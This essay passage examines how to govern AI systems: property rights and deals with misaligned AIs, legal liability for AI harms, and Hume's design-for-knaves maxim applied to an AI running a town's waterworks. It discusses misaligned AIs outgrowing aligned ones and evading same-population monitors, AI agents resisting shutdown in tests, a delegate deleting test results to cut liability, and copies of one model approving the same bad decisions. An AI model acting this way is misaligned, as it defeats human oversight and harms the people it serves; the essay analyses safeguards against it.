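Salib and Goldstein accept part of this. They think the outcome depends on what AI systems are short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips can trade energy and medicine with them. An AI that is short of energy would do better to seize the power stations and let people "starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable AI might solve that problem by building fusion reactors. But it could seize the existing power stations long before the reactors were ready.

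Competition among workers is another difficulty. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), an AI pays a supplier what their cooperation is worth only if it can't get the same cooperation elsewhere. AI systems might depend completely on human technicians and still pay each one very little, because a million others could do the same repair.

### Property for people who no longer work

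Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that people could be safe even if nobody needed their work. They would live on rents and dividends, and AI systems would leave them alone in order to protect property in general. He compares this to Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and divide that property among themselves. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder whose property was next, and would stop working and investing.

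Assadi points to Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the government seized industry and requisitioned crops, and the economy collapsed. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures weren't the only cause. Assadi wouldn't give property to current models, because he thinks an owner needs goals that persist from one situation to another.

In episode 48 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk, the interviewer Daniel Filan objected that AI systems could agree to rob only those who produce nothing, and every productive system would still feel safe. Assadi replied that newer models will eventually make today's productive systems obsolete too, so a system that expects to live on its savings one day shouldn't help set a precedent that the unproductive lose everything. Filan doubted that AI systems would fear obsolescence if engineers could keep upgrading them.

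History also suggests that owners can exclude a group for a long time without endangering themselves. The marriage laws that once let a husband's creditors take his wife's property didn't make men fear for their own property. AI systems could also lawfully press for a land tax that they could easily afford but most people couldn't.

Assadi admits that his argument fails if a single AI overtakes everyone else, because that AI would have no other owners to worry about. He puts the chance of a rapid, self-sustaining jump in AI software at 5 to 10 percent and otherwise expects AI systems to join the economy gradually, alongside people.

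He also thinks property rights would make companies work harder on alignment. If an AI could keep its wages, the company that trained it would recover the cost only if the AI chose to give it some of those wages. This would give companies a reason to build AI systems that are generous to their makers, but those systems may not be considerate to anyone else.

### Paying AI systems to cooperate

Some researchers want to make deals with AI systems before any law changes. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying early misaligned systems that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. In return, these systems would help people stop more dangerous ones built later. Alexa Pan, a Redwood researcher, told Transformer in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that it doesn't matter whether the systems have inner experiences, as long as they respond to incentives.

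For a promise of payment to work, the AI has to believe people will keep it. If it sees only a one in ten chance that they will, it will treat a promise of $1 million as worth $100,000. Redwood Research concludes that people would have to offer more to make up for the doubt. But a bigger promise is also more tempting to break, so raising the offer may lower the AI's confidence further.

An AI is also badly placed to check whether a deal with it has been kept. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* calls its position "very vulnerable", because people control so much of what it sees and remembers. A right to sue only partly solves this, because a company that wanted to cheat could show its AI a forged bank statement or court judgment and erase its memory of the original deal.

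For this reason, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. For example, the company could provide an hour of computing time immediately instead of promising a share of future wealth. A comment in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* adds that even a sincere company can't guarantee its long-term promises, because it may later lack the power to keep them. Quick deals avoid that problem, but they leave the AI with less to lose later.

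### How AI systems could end up owning most things

AI systems could come to own most of the world's wealth without breaking any laws. If they started with 1 percent of it and their holdings grew by 20 percent a year while everyone else's grew by 3 percent, they would own half after about 30 years. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* accepts that humanity's influence could become very small, but argues that individuals could still do well, as aristocrats did when they adapted to a changing world. However, the people who replaced the aristocrats still needed food and clean air, and AIs don't.

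Ownership could also favour the least generous systems. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models a population of AI systems that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned systems give people 10 percent of their resources and misaligned ones give nothing. If monitors catch one misaligned system in five and confiscate 40 percent of its resources, misaligned systems lose 8 percent on average. That is less than aligned systems give away, so the misaligned ones grow faster.

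Confiscating 60 percent would raise the cost to 12 percent and reverse this. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, they catch fewer offenders as misaligned systems spread. With these figures, misaligned systems take over once they make up more than a sixth of the population.

Salib and Goldstein agree that rights could help a moderately powerful AI become unbeatable. They answer that conflict is practically certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it. That certainty comes from their game-theoretic model, and if conflict is less likely than the model implies, rights could make disaster more likely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of conflict without rights and people would lose half the time, so the chance of disaster is 5 percent. If rights cut the chance of conflict to 6 percent but made the AI strong enough to win every time, the chance of disaster would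 rise to 6 percent.

They would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. It would also deny them a right to privacy and a right to copy themselves. An AI that owned property could be fined for breaking these rules. The fine would depend on how much power the AI stood to gain rather than on immediate harm, since buying a weapon may harm nobody at first.

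*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI own its weights and the computers it needs, with a right to them as inalienable as a person's right to their own body. This would reassure the AI, but it would mean that no fine could take what it values most. Critics of AI rights worry that such protection would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already balance one right against another and could allow a shutdown after a proper legal procedure.

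Treating AI systems as legal persons could also obscure human responsibility for the harm they do. Suppose a company trains an AI contractor and sets it up as a separate legal person with $50,000 of its own, and the contractor's faulty design floods a street and does $10 million of damage. The residents could win their case against the contractor but collect only $50,000, while the company blamed the machine. A legislature could prevent this by keeping the company liable too, but companies would have a strong reason to lobby against the law.

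### An official with a bank account

Salib and Goldstein's model is about AI systems that have their own aims and trade with people. A trader is free to seek the best price, but an official who sells decisions to the highest bidder is taking bribes. If an AI delegate running a town's waterworks had savings, it might invest them in a data centre company that wanted the town's water. It would then have the same conflict of interest as a member of Congress who owns shares in a company she regulates.

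The town could let the delegate invest only in funds that cover the whole market. It could also hold back the delegate's pay until auditors had reviewed its work, as some Italian cities did with a podestà. Suppose the town holds back $1 million and has a one in five chance of detecting a corrupt decision. The delegate then expects to lose $200,000 by taking a bribe, so any larger bribe would be worth taking.

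A delegate with no use for money couldn't be bribed with it. One that secretly wants more computing power might accept it as a bribe whether or not the law lets it own anything, and holding back its pay could then help. But a town that suspected its delegate of such a desire would do better to appoint a different one.

Banning the delegate from owning property could also conflict with giving property to AI systems in general. Genoa extended its ban on local business to the podestà's close relatives, because he might have favoured them. An AI delegate's nearest equivalent to relatives would be other copies of the same model, and perhaps its successors, if it cares what happens to them. If thousands of those copies worked in the private economy, a ban that covered them all would take away the property meant to keep them peaceful.

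## Holding people answerable for what AI systems decide

A town could give its AI delegate no property and hold people answerable for its mistakes. If the delegate ran the waterworks badly, the town could sue the company that built it or dismiss the official who supervised it. The law already treats most machines this way, and the approach doesn't require anyone to find out what the delegate wants. The people held answerable have jobs and money to lose, so the threat of a penalty gives them a familiar reason to be careful.

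### Who answers for a machine that learns?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines don't fit the usual way of assigning responsibility for products. Normally people hold the user responsible if a product works as expected, and the maker if it doesn't. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

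Matthias imagined an office lift that learns from the building's traffic and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building told the lift to do that. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The lift wasn't faulty, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concluded that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, and he called this a responsibility gap.

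Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers can't control a system that learns from experience, and they may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets. The commander sent it into battle but didn't choose the target. Nobody can punish the aircraft unless it can suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but can't bear full responsibility for them. He concluded that using these weapons is unfair either to the victims, if nobody answers for their deaths, or to an officer who answers for a machine's decision.

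A common reply is that somebody chose to use a machine they knew to be unpredictable. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This seems fairer to officers if they can refuse without losing their jobs. A general who expected to answer for every death would also have good reason to turn down a weapon she didn't trust.

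Courts can also make people pay for harm without blaming them, under a rule called strict liability. As the law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*, someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger has to compensate anyone injured as a result, however careful they were. Strict liability closes the gap for compensation, but imprisoning someone for harm that nobody could have foreseen would still be unjust.

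Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue in *Find the Gap* that the debate about knowledge and control misses the main problem. A doctor who overlooks a disease may be unable to say why, even in hindsight, yet nobody doubts that she must answer for it. She is vulnerable to the patient's anger, and she could lose her reputation or her job. If the patient instead uploads test results to an autonomous system, and the only doctor involved checks a sample of its diagnoses, nobody is vulnerable in this way. The first doctor doesn't suffer from the disease herself, so her vulnerability comes from sanctions, some of which, such as shame, don't require a court.

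### Blaming whoever is nearest

A sanction can also fall on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but what they protect is the technology. One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe.

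In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but they didn't charge Uber. The driver was partly at fault, because she had been streaming a television show on her phone. But Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking and was relying on her to stay alert for hours while the car drove itself.

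A Florida jury divided the blame in a similar case in August 2025. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot had bent down to find his phone when the car hit and killed a young woman. The jury held him two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla contested the verdict.

Office workers can be in the safety driver's position too. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* cites reports that doctors at the insurer Cigna, using an automated review system, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, imagine a therapist who must take over whenever one of several chatbots triggers an alarm, and who is liable if something goes wrong. A harsher penalty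 wouldn't give her time to read all the conversations.

Companies can also pass responsibility to their customers. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) object to disclaimers that tell chatbot users to check important facts, when the companies have designed the chatbots to sound confident. They accept that some users deserve penalties, such as lawyers who cite invented cases in court.

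### When nobody clearly has to pay

AI agents already delete databases, advise patients and write legal documents. Medsker and Virmani (2026) warn in *The accountability vacuum* that the law isn't ready for them. A study described in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) considers who could be blamed when an agent does damage: the agent, its owner, the company that provides the model, or an outsider who may have tricked it. Under current rules, none of them is clearly responsible.

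Even when the responsible company is obvious, it may pay very little if few victims complain. In 2023, families of dead patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm to deny care that doctors had approved. They say the company knew the algorithm had a 90 percent error rate and counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made all the decisions. The case was still going in April 2026, when *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discussed it. If an insurer wrongly denied 1,000 claims of $10,000 each and only ten patients appealed, all successfully, it would pay $100,000 and keep $9.9 million.

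Killoran and Park think public blame can help investigators even when people blame the AI itself, which can't be morally responsible. If patients complain that they don't know how a system works, its designers may have explained too little. If staff complain that they couldn't change its decision, their employer may have given it too much authority. Moral outrage suggests the system has broken a rule people share. Their argument seems sensible, but at Three Mile Island public blame would have led investigators to the operators and away from the managers.

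### A company that can't pay

Even a court that always identifies the responsible company can't deter it if the company has too little to lose. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. The fund manager with the hidden-loss strategy was in this position, and so is any AI company that could do more damage than it could pay for.

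Suppose a company worth $1 billion wants to release a system that has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is 1 percent of $1 billion, or $10 million. A safety measure that costs $50 million and halves the risk would spare the public $500 million on average but save the company only $5 million, so the company doesn't buy it.

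Strict liability can do worse here than the ordinary rule of negligence, under which a company pays only if it was careless. Suppose the safety measure costs $8 million and courts regard it as proper care. Under negligence, buying it frees the company from liability and saves it the full $10 million, so the company buys it. Under strict liability, the company doesn't buy it because doing so would save only $5 million. But negligence requires courts to know what proper care is. It also lets a careful company ignore the remaining risk, so the company has no reason to cancel a project that is too dangerous even when done carefully.

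The largest AI developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay large damages, but not enough to cover a pandemic. At $10 million a life, ten million deaths would come to $100 trillion.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting some of the damages for an AI catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident of a kind that could have become a catastrophe, the developer would pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. He would combine this with strict liability.

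Suppose the company in the example is worth $20 billion and has a 10 percent chance of a near miss. It already expects to lose $200 million from the disaster itself. If a court charged it $8 billion after a near miss, it would expect to lose another $800 million, which brings the total to the full $1 billion. A $50 million safety measure that halved both risks would now save the company $500 million, so it would buy the measure.

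The smaller company couldn't pay $8 billion. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by Weil, describes a further proposal to make developers carry more insurance as their models gain potentially dangerous capabilities. Full cover for the $100 billion disaster would cost about $1 billion, so a company would go ahead only if the project was worth that much. But if the insurer can't tell how careful the company is, it charges the same premium whether or not the company takes care, and the company has no reason to spend anything on safety. Shavell gives the example of an insured nuclear utility that skimps on training its operators.

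| Rule for the $1 billion company | Expected loss or premium | Most it would pay to halve the risks |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if it could somehow pay in full | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Strict liability, up to what it owns | $10 million | $5 million |
| The same, and it also loses everything after a near miss | $110 million | $55 million |
| Full insurance, insurer can see its precautions | $1 billion | $500 million |
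| Full insurance, insurer can't see them | $1 billion | Nothing |

Insurers can check whether a company has installed equipment more easily than they can judge how well the company trains a model. Other developers might be better judges. If any American nuclear plant has a serious accident, all the operators must contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion, which gives each a stake in the others' safety. Shavell (2005) also considers requiring a minimum level of assets. That rule would shut out some companies that would have been careful, and in AI it would favour the biggest developers.

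Weil's scheme could also encourage companies to prevent near misses in ways that don't prevent the disaster. The $20 billion company would save $720 million by making near misses ten times rarer, even if the disaster remained just as likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would base damages on how much preventing that kind of near miss would also help prevent the catastrophe. That is the right measure, but a jury would find it very hard to estimate. He also concedes, in a piece for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability works poorly for disasters unlikely to give any warning. It can't make a developer pay for pushing its rivals into a reckless race either.

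### The law in late 2026

No country has come close to adopting all of Weil's plan. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, American victims usually have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits. The White House published a national AI framework in March 2026, and cybersecurity agencies from the United States and allied countries issued guidance on AI agents in May. *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*, published by Compare the Cloud, reports that neither fully settles who is accountable for what agents do.

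Some governments have at least stopped companies from blaming their AI systems for harm. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Under Singapore's framework for AI agents, also from January, organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' behaviour. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for misinforming a passenger about refunds, and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

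European Union countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person must show that a system was defective but does not have to show that its maker was careless. The directive protects individuals, not businesses, and the consultancy Praesum (2026) notes that the big AI vendors considerably limit, in their contracts, what they owe their customers.

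Criminal law leaves a wider gap because it usually requires a guilty state of mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent could commit a crime for which nobody is responsible, since none of the people involved fully controls it.

### Do developers share the public's fate?

AI developers would die in the same pandemic as everyone else, but they also keep much of the profit from taking a risk. Suppose the head of an AI company would gain $100 million by releasing a system early, which adds a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth. Even if he values his own life at $10 billion, his expected loss is only $10 million, so if he calculates this way he releases the system, even though the expected death toll is about 8 million people.

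He may care about those people, or fear death more than this calculation assumes. He may also be wrong about the odds, like the mortgage specialists who bought second homes just before the crash. And if he expects a rival to release something equally dangerous anyway, waiting does little to protect him.

A director's own exposure doesn't grow with the number of victims. Liability partly corrects this by making the company pay damages that do grow with that number. This works until the damages exceed what the company owns, and limited liability still protects the director's savings. Liability adds nothing after a catastrophe that kills everyone, because no court would be left to collect the money.

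A penalty can only influence the people who design, install and supervise an AI delegate. A company that fears a lawsuit will test its waterworks system more thoroughly, and may watch it more closely once it is running. But the threat of a lawsuit gives the delegate itself no reason to replace a filter on time. It will decide well only if the people who feared the lawsuit have built it to.

Designers could train the delegate to count the company's legal costs as a cost of its own decisions. But those costs depend on what the victims can prove, so a delegate that had let lead into the water could reduce the costs either by replacing the filter or by deleting the test results.

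## Hume's rule: design institutions as if every official were a knave

A town that can't tell whether its AI delegate would replace the filter or delete the test results could plan for the worse of the two. Hume's *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741) is the classic statement of this approach. Hume reports a maxim of political writers that those who design institutions should suppose "every man" to be a selfish knave. Otherwise, these writers thought, people's liberty and property would depend on their rulers' goodwill, and they would have no security at all.

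### True in politics, false in fact

Hume accepted the maxim but found it "somewhat strange" that it should be true in politics when it is false in fact, since most people aren't knaves. He attributed this to people behaving worse in groups. Fear of disgrace restrains people who act alone, but someone who does a shameful thing for his party can count on its approval and soon learns to ignore what his opponents think.

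In *Are Two Knaves Better than One?*, Farrant and Paganelli (2005) restate this as a problem of shared blame. Suppose an act would earn an official $500 but damage his reputation, and he would pay $1,000 to avoid that damage. If he would bear the blame alone, he refuses. If he belongs to a party of 100 that shares the blame equally, he would pay only $10 to avoid his share, so he goes ahead. Hume was more pessimistic, because he thought a party may applaud the act.

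Majority voting makes the problem worse. If 51 of 100 senators vote for their private interest, the senate acts as though the other 49 had no concern for the public. So the maxim requires only that a majority might vote like knaves, not that every senator is one.

### Blocking and steering

Hume's method has two parts. One is to block harmful acts, for instance by requiring a second signature on every large payment. The other is to use the knave's greed and ambition to make him serve the public. A second signature can stop an official whatever his motives, but a bonus for good work influences only an official who wants money.

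Hume's main example was a case of steering officials through their self-interest. He thought the House of Commons could take over the whole British government whenever it liked. The king's veto had become a formality, and only the Commons could grant money, so it could have attached conditions to each grant until the king had no power left. Hume argued that it didn't do this because most of its members would have lost by it. The Crown had many offices and honours to give away, and a member who hoped for one had a reason to keep the Crown strong. Critics called this corruption, and Hume replied that some of it was necessary, though he wouldn't defend secret bribes.

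Farrant and Paganelli describe this as individual knavery holding collective knavery in check, and they say Hume relied on nothing else. That seems too strong, because Hume wrote that the Crown's offices would control the House "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part" of it. If 30 of 100 members are honest and want to preserve the constitution, the Crown has to win over only 21 of the other 70 for a majority. Hume's example therefore works partly because some members are honest, even though his maxim assumes that every member is a knave.

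Alexander Hamilton took the maxim from Hume's essay, and his ally James Madison used similar reasoning to defend the proposed US Constitution. In *Federalist 51* (1788), Madison wanted to give each branch of government both the "constitutional means" and the "personal motives" to resist the others. The means, which include a presidential veto and a legislature with two chambers, let one body block another. The motives come from officials' attachment to the power of their own office, so that one official's ambition counteracts another's. Madison also wanted each branch to depend as little as possible on the others for its pay. He called these arrangements "auxiliary precautions" because they supplement elections.

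### The case for planning for the worst

The economists Brennan and Buchanan (1985) give the fullest modern defence of Hume's maxim in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*. They compare a constitution to a contract with a builder. A client chooses a builder with a good reputation and doesn't expect him to cheat. But she and her lawyer draw up the contract as if he were a rogue, because its purpose is to protect her if he does cheat.

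Their second argument is that bad conduct does more harm than good conduct does good. Their example is monopolies, which raise prices by producing too little. The loss to society grows with the square of the shortfall. Suppose half of all monopolists produce 10 units too few, causing a loss of 100 each, and the other half act in the public interest and cause no loss. The average shortfall is 5, which would cause a loss of 25 at a single firm, but the actual average loss is 50. A designer who represents all monopolists by one typical firm would have to assume a shortfall of about 7, rather than the average of 5, to get the correct loss.

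This supports some pessimism, though less than Hume's maxim requires. If only one monopolist in ten misbehaves, the average loss is 10, and a designer who treats all firms as alike should imagine each with a shortfall of about 3. The designer could also calculate the average loss directly from the mix of good and bad firms, without assuming that they are all alike. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice* goes further and argues that all existing defences of this assumption fail.

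Brennan and Buchanan also think that a few knaves can corrupt everyone else. In one of their examples, a mildly generous person cooperates only if she expects at least 90 percent of the people she meets to do the same, and otherwise acts selfishly to protect herself. On this view, strict rules help honest people stay honest. They admit that strict rules have a drawback, since a law that requires a balanced government budget would also restrain a far-sighted politician with a good reason to borrow.

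### Does distrust make people worse?

The economist Bruno Frey objected in 1997 that rules written for knaves can destroy decent people's willingness to behave well, an effect economists call crowding out. In *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues*, Frey (2002) says that a constitution must still be strict enough to deter exploitation but should also convey trust, and he recommends letting citizens vote directly on laws.

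Switzerland offers some support. *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) reports a comparison of the country's 26 cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. In the cantons with the most direct democracy, the share of income that taxpayers hid was 7.7 percentage points below average, after allowing for other differences. More frequent audits and higher fines had no clear effect. But those cantons may have had more public-spirited citizens to begin with. A referendum also lets voters overrule politicians they don't trust, so Hume might well have approved of it.

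The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) followed ten centres for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for being more than ten minutes late. Day care cost about $380 a month. The fine ended after week 16.

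| Average late pick-ups per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups doubled and didn't fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest two explanations and say they can't rule out either. Parents may have seen the teacher's patience as a favour they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Or they may have been selfish all along, but unsure before the fine what would happen if they were late too often, and perhaps afraid that the centre would expel their child. When the fine was introduced, they learned that the worst penalty was $2.70.

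Only the first explanation involves a loss of virtue. If the second is right, the parents were knaves from the start, and the centres replaced a vague but worrying threat with a small, known penalty.

Other experiments make crowding out more plausible. *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* (Bowles 2008) reviewed 41 of them and found that incentives usually weakened moral motives but occasionally strengthened them. In one, people in rural Colombia who depended on forests for their living played a game in which each decided how much to take from a shared forest. At first they took about midway between what was best for the group and what was best for themselves. When they could talk to each other, they took less. Other groups instead faced a limit, with a fine too small to make obeying it profitable. These groups obeyed at first, but by the last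 three rounds they were taking almost as much as a purely selfish player would.

Fines don't always have this effect. In later online surveys describing the day-care problem, respondents said they would be late less often if there was a fine, and went back to their earlier answers once it ended. They were only imagining being late, but a French town got a similar result with real parents. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studied Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013.

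Deschamps and Pénin credit the way the town introduced the fines. Parents helped to design them, and the town talked about the trouble that lateness caused staff rather than the money it cost. The fines also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. As a last resort, the town could exclude a child, a threat that would have worked on knaves too. All of this happened at once in one town, so it's impossible to say which part mattered most.

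Moderate enforcement may be the worst choice. In Bohnet and Frey's model, people keep their contracts when enforcement is strong or weak, but not when it is in between. Moderate enforcement can discourage people from behaving well out of principle without giving them enough selfish reason to do so. A laboratory experiment supported the model's prediction about this crowding out.

### A knave with unknown wants

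Some AI agents have resisted being switched off in tests, so nobody can assume that an AI delegate will behave well. This is a good case for applying Hume's maxim to them, but half of his method depends on knowing what a knave wants.

Hume's knaves wanted money, office and honours. The Crown could steer members of Parliament because it had these things to give, just as Genoa could steer its podestà with a salary and the hope of another post. A town that assumes its AI delegate is a knave assumes that training went wrong, without knowing how. The delegate might want more computing power, or to finish each task as fast as possible, or something that nobody has thought of. An offer of extra computing time would steer it only in the first case. Letting AI systems own property has the same limitation.

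Blocking doesn't require this knowledge. If *h* is the most harm a delegate can do with one decision, and *n* is the number of decisions it can make before somebody reviews them, the most harm it can do between reviews is

*h* × *n*.

Suppose the delegate can spend up to $10,000 on each decision, makes at most five decisions a day, and has its work reviewed every 20 days. It can waste at most $1 million before the review, regardless of its goals. Halving the spending limit would halve the maximum loss.

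Several kinds of safeguard remain useful when the town knows nothing about the delegate's aims.

| Safeguard | Example at the waterworks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow powers | The delegate plans repairs but can't set prices or dismiss staff | The town loses any improvement that needs wider powers |
| Reversible decisions | The delegate can change bills, which the town can refund, but people must approve changes to water treatment | Some urgent decisions can't wait for approval |
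| Divided authority | A separate office must agree to large contracts | Both may make the same mistake |
| Outside review | Auditors from outside the water department examine past decisions | They may not understand what they are reading |
| Right to withdraw the mandate | The council can end the delegation at any time, without having to prove a fault | It is useless if nobody else can run the plant |

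Madison's form of divided authority relies on rivalry, but two AI systems might not care which of them had more power. Requiring both to agree can still help. If each would approve a bad contract one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve it only one time in 100. But if they are copies of the same model, the chance could be close to one in ten.

The people around the delegate are easier to influence, because they want what Hume's knaves wanted. An auditor cares about her income and reputation, so the town can reward her for finding faults and keep the water department from setting her pay. Hume's remark about groups also applies. If a committee of twelve has the power to suspend the delegate, each member bears little of the blame for failing to use it. One named official would feel more of the disgrace, but she would also need enough time and information to do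 the job.

The people who write the rules need watching too. Farrant and Paganelli criticize Buchanan for treating officials as knaves but implicitly relying on angels to write and enforce the constitution. A company that sells AI delegates will probably want them to have wide powers, and a council that wants to save money may agree. If the company and the council set the limits alone, the limits are likely to be loose.

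### Is it affordable?

Precautions can do more harm than the abuses they prevent. Vermeule's *Optimizing Constitutionalism* discusses Hamilton's objections to a ban on keeping an army in peacetime. Hamilton thought a government facing invasion would ignore the ban. If it obeyed, it could not prepare for the attack, and a foreign conqueror could destroy liberty as surely as a tyrant at home. Vermeule concludes that designers should weigh the risks a precaution creates against the ones it removes, and accept some abuse because preventing all of it would do more harm.

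As a rough guide, a restriction that costs *c* a year and fully prevents a harm of *H* is worth having if the yearly chance of that harm is greater than *c* / *H*. A restriction that costs $1 million a year is worth having against a $1 billion disaster if the yearly chance is above one in 1,000, but against a $2 million loss only if the chance is above one in two. A town can therefore reasonably be very suspicious about water treatment and fairly relaxed about the order in which its delegate repairs leaks.

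Checking can become too expensive as the delegate becomes more capable. Suppose it proposes 1,000 improvements a year, each worth $5,000, and people can check each one for $1,000. After paying for the checks, the town keeps $4 million of the $5 million. Now suppose a better model proposes 10,000 improvements, each also worth $5,000 but so complicated that it costs $6,000 to check. Checking them all would cost more than they are worth. The town could check only the proposals that might do serious damage, if it could tell which ones those were.

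Blocking also depends on the designers' foresight. Hume's knaves were no cleverer than the people who wrote constitutions to restrain them, but a very capable delegate may find harmful uses for its powers that nobody anticipated. Narrow powers and reversible decisions probably work best, because they limit the possible damage without requiring anyone to predict every bad act. Hume noticed a related problem with kings. Their ability varies, so a power "too great in one hand, may become too little in another". Limits that suit one model may be too loose for its successor, so a town would have to reconsider them whenever it upgraded the model.

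Even good limits may not last. Vermeule observes that in emergencies judges have often claimed to find clear legal authority for a president's actions in laws that were far from clear. A council facing a burst main or a budget shortfall would also be tempted to loosen the limits on its delegate. The right to withdraw the mandate is especially easy to lose this way. Suppose the delegate saves the town $2 million a year, and a team of engineers who could take over costs $600,000. In every year that the delegate works well, the engineers will look like a waste of money. If the council lets them go, it can still vote to dismiss the delegate, but then nobody will be able to run the plant.

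Madison warned against relying on a power "independent of the society" to protect one group from another, because it might side with the oppressor or turn against both groups. He was thinking of hereditary rulers, but an AI delegate that a town couldn't do without would be in much the same position.

### Would distrust make an AI delegate worse?

Incentives can crowd out people's moral motives, but the same may not be true of AI systems. Bowles thinks incentives often backfire because people want to see themselves as dignified, independent and moral, and resent being treated otherwise. An AI delegate may have no such wish, although a model trained on human writing might still respond to an insult as a person would.

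The wording of the instructions seems a more likely problem. Bowles found that an incentive can signal that selfishness is appropriate, and small changes in the instructions had large effects on the AI models in the simulated nuclear crises. A delegate whose instructions described it as a probable cheat might behave more like one. The effect could outlast a single task if developers trained the model in such conditions. Parents at the Haifa centres kept arriving late after the fine ended, and a model that had learned to break any rule when the gain outweighed the penalty might keep doing so in its next job.

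Developers could test this by giving the same model the same work under trusting and suspicious instructions. In the meantime, most of the safeguards in the table carry little risk of this kind, because they contain no accusation and put no price on misconduct. A delegate that can't spend more than $10,000 has no fine to weigh against the benefit of spending more. The town can also keep choosing the best-behaved model it can find, just as Brennan and Buchanan's client looked for an honest builder before her lawyer wrote a contract that assumed a dishonest one.
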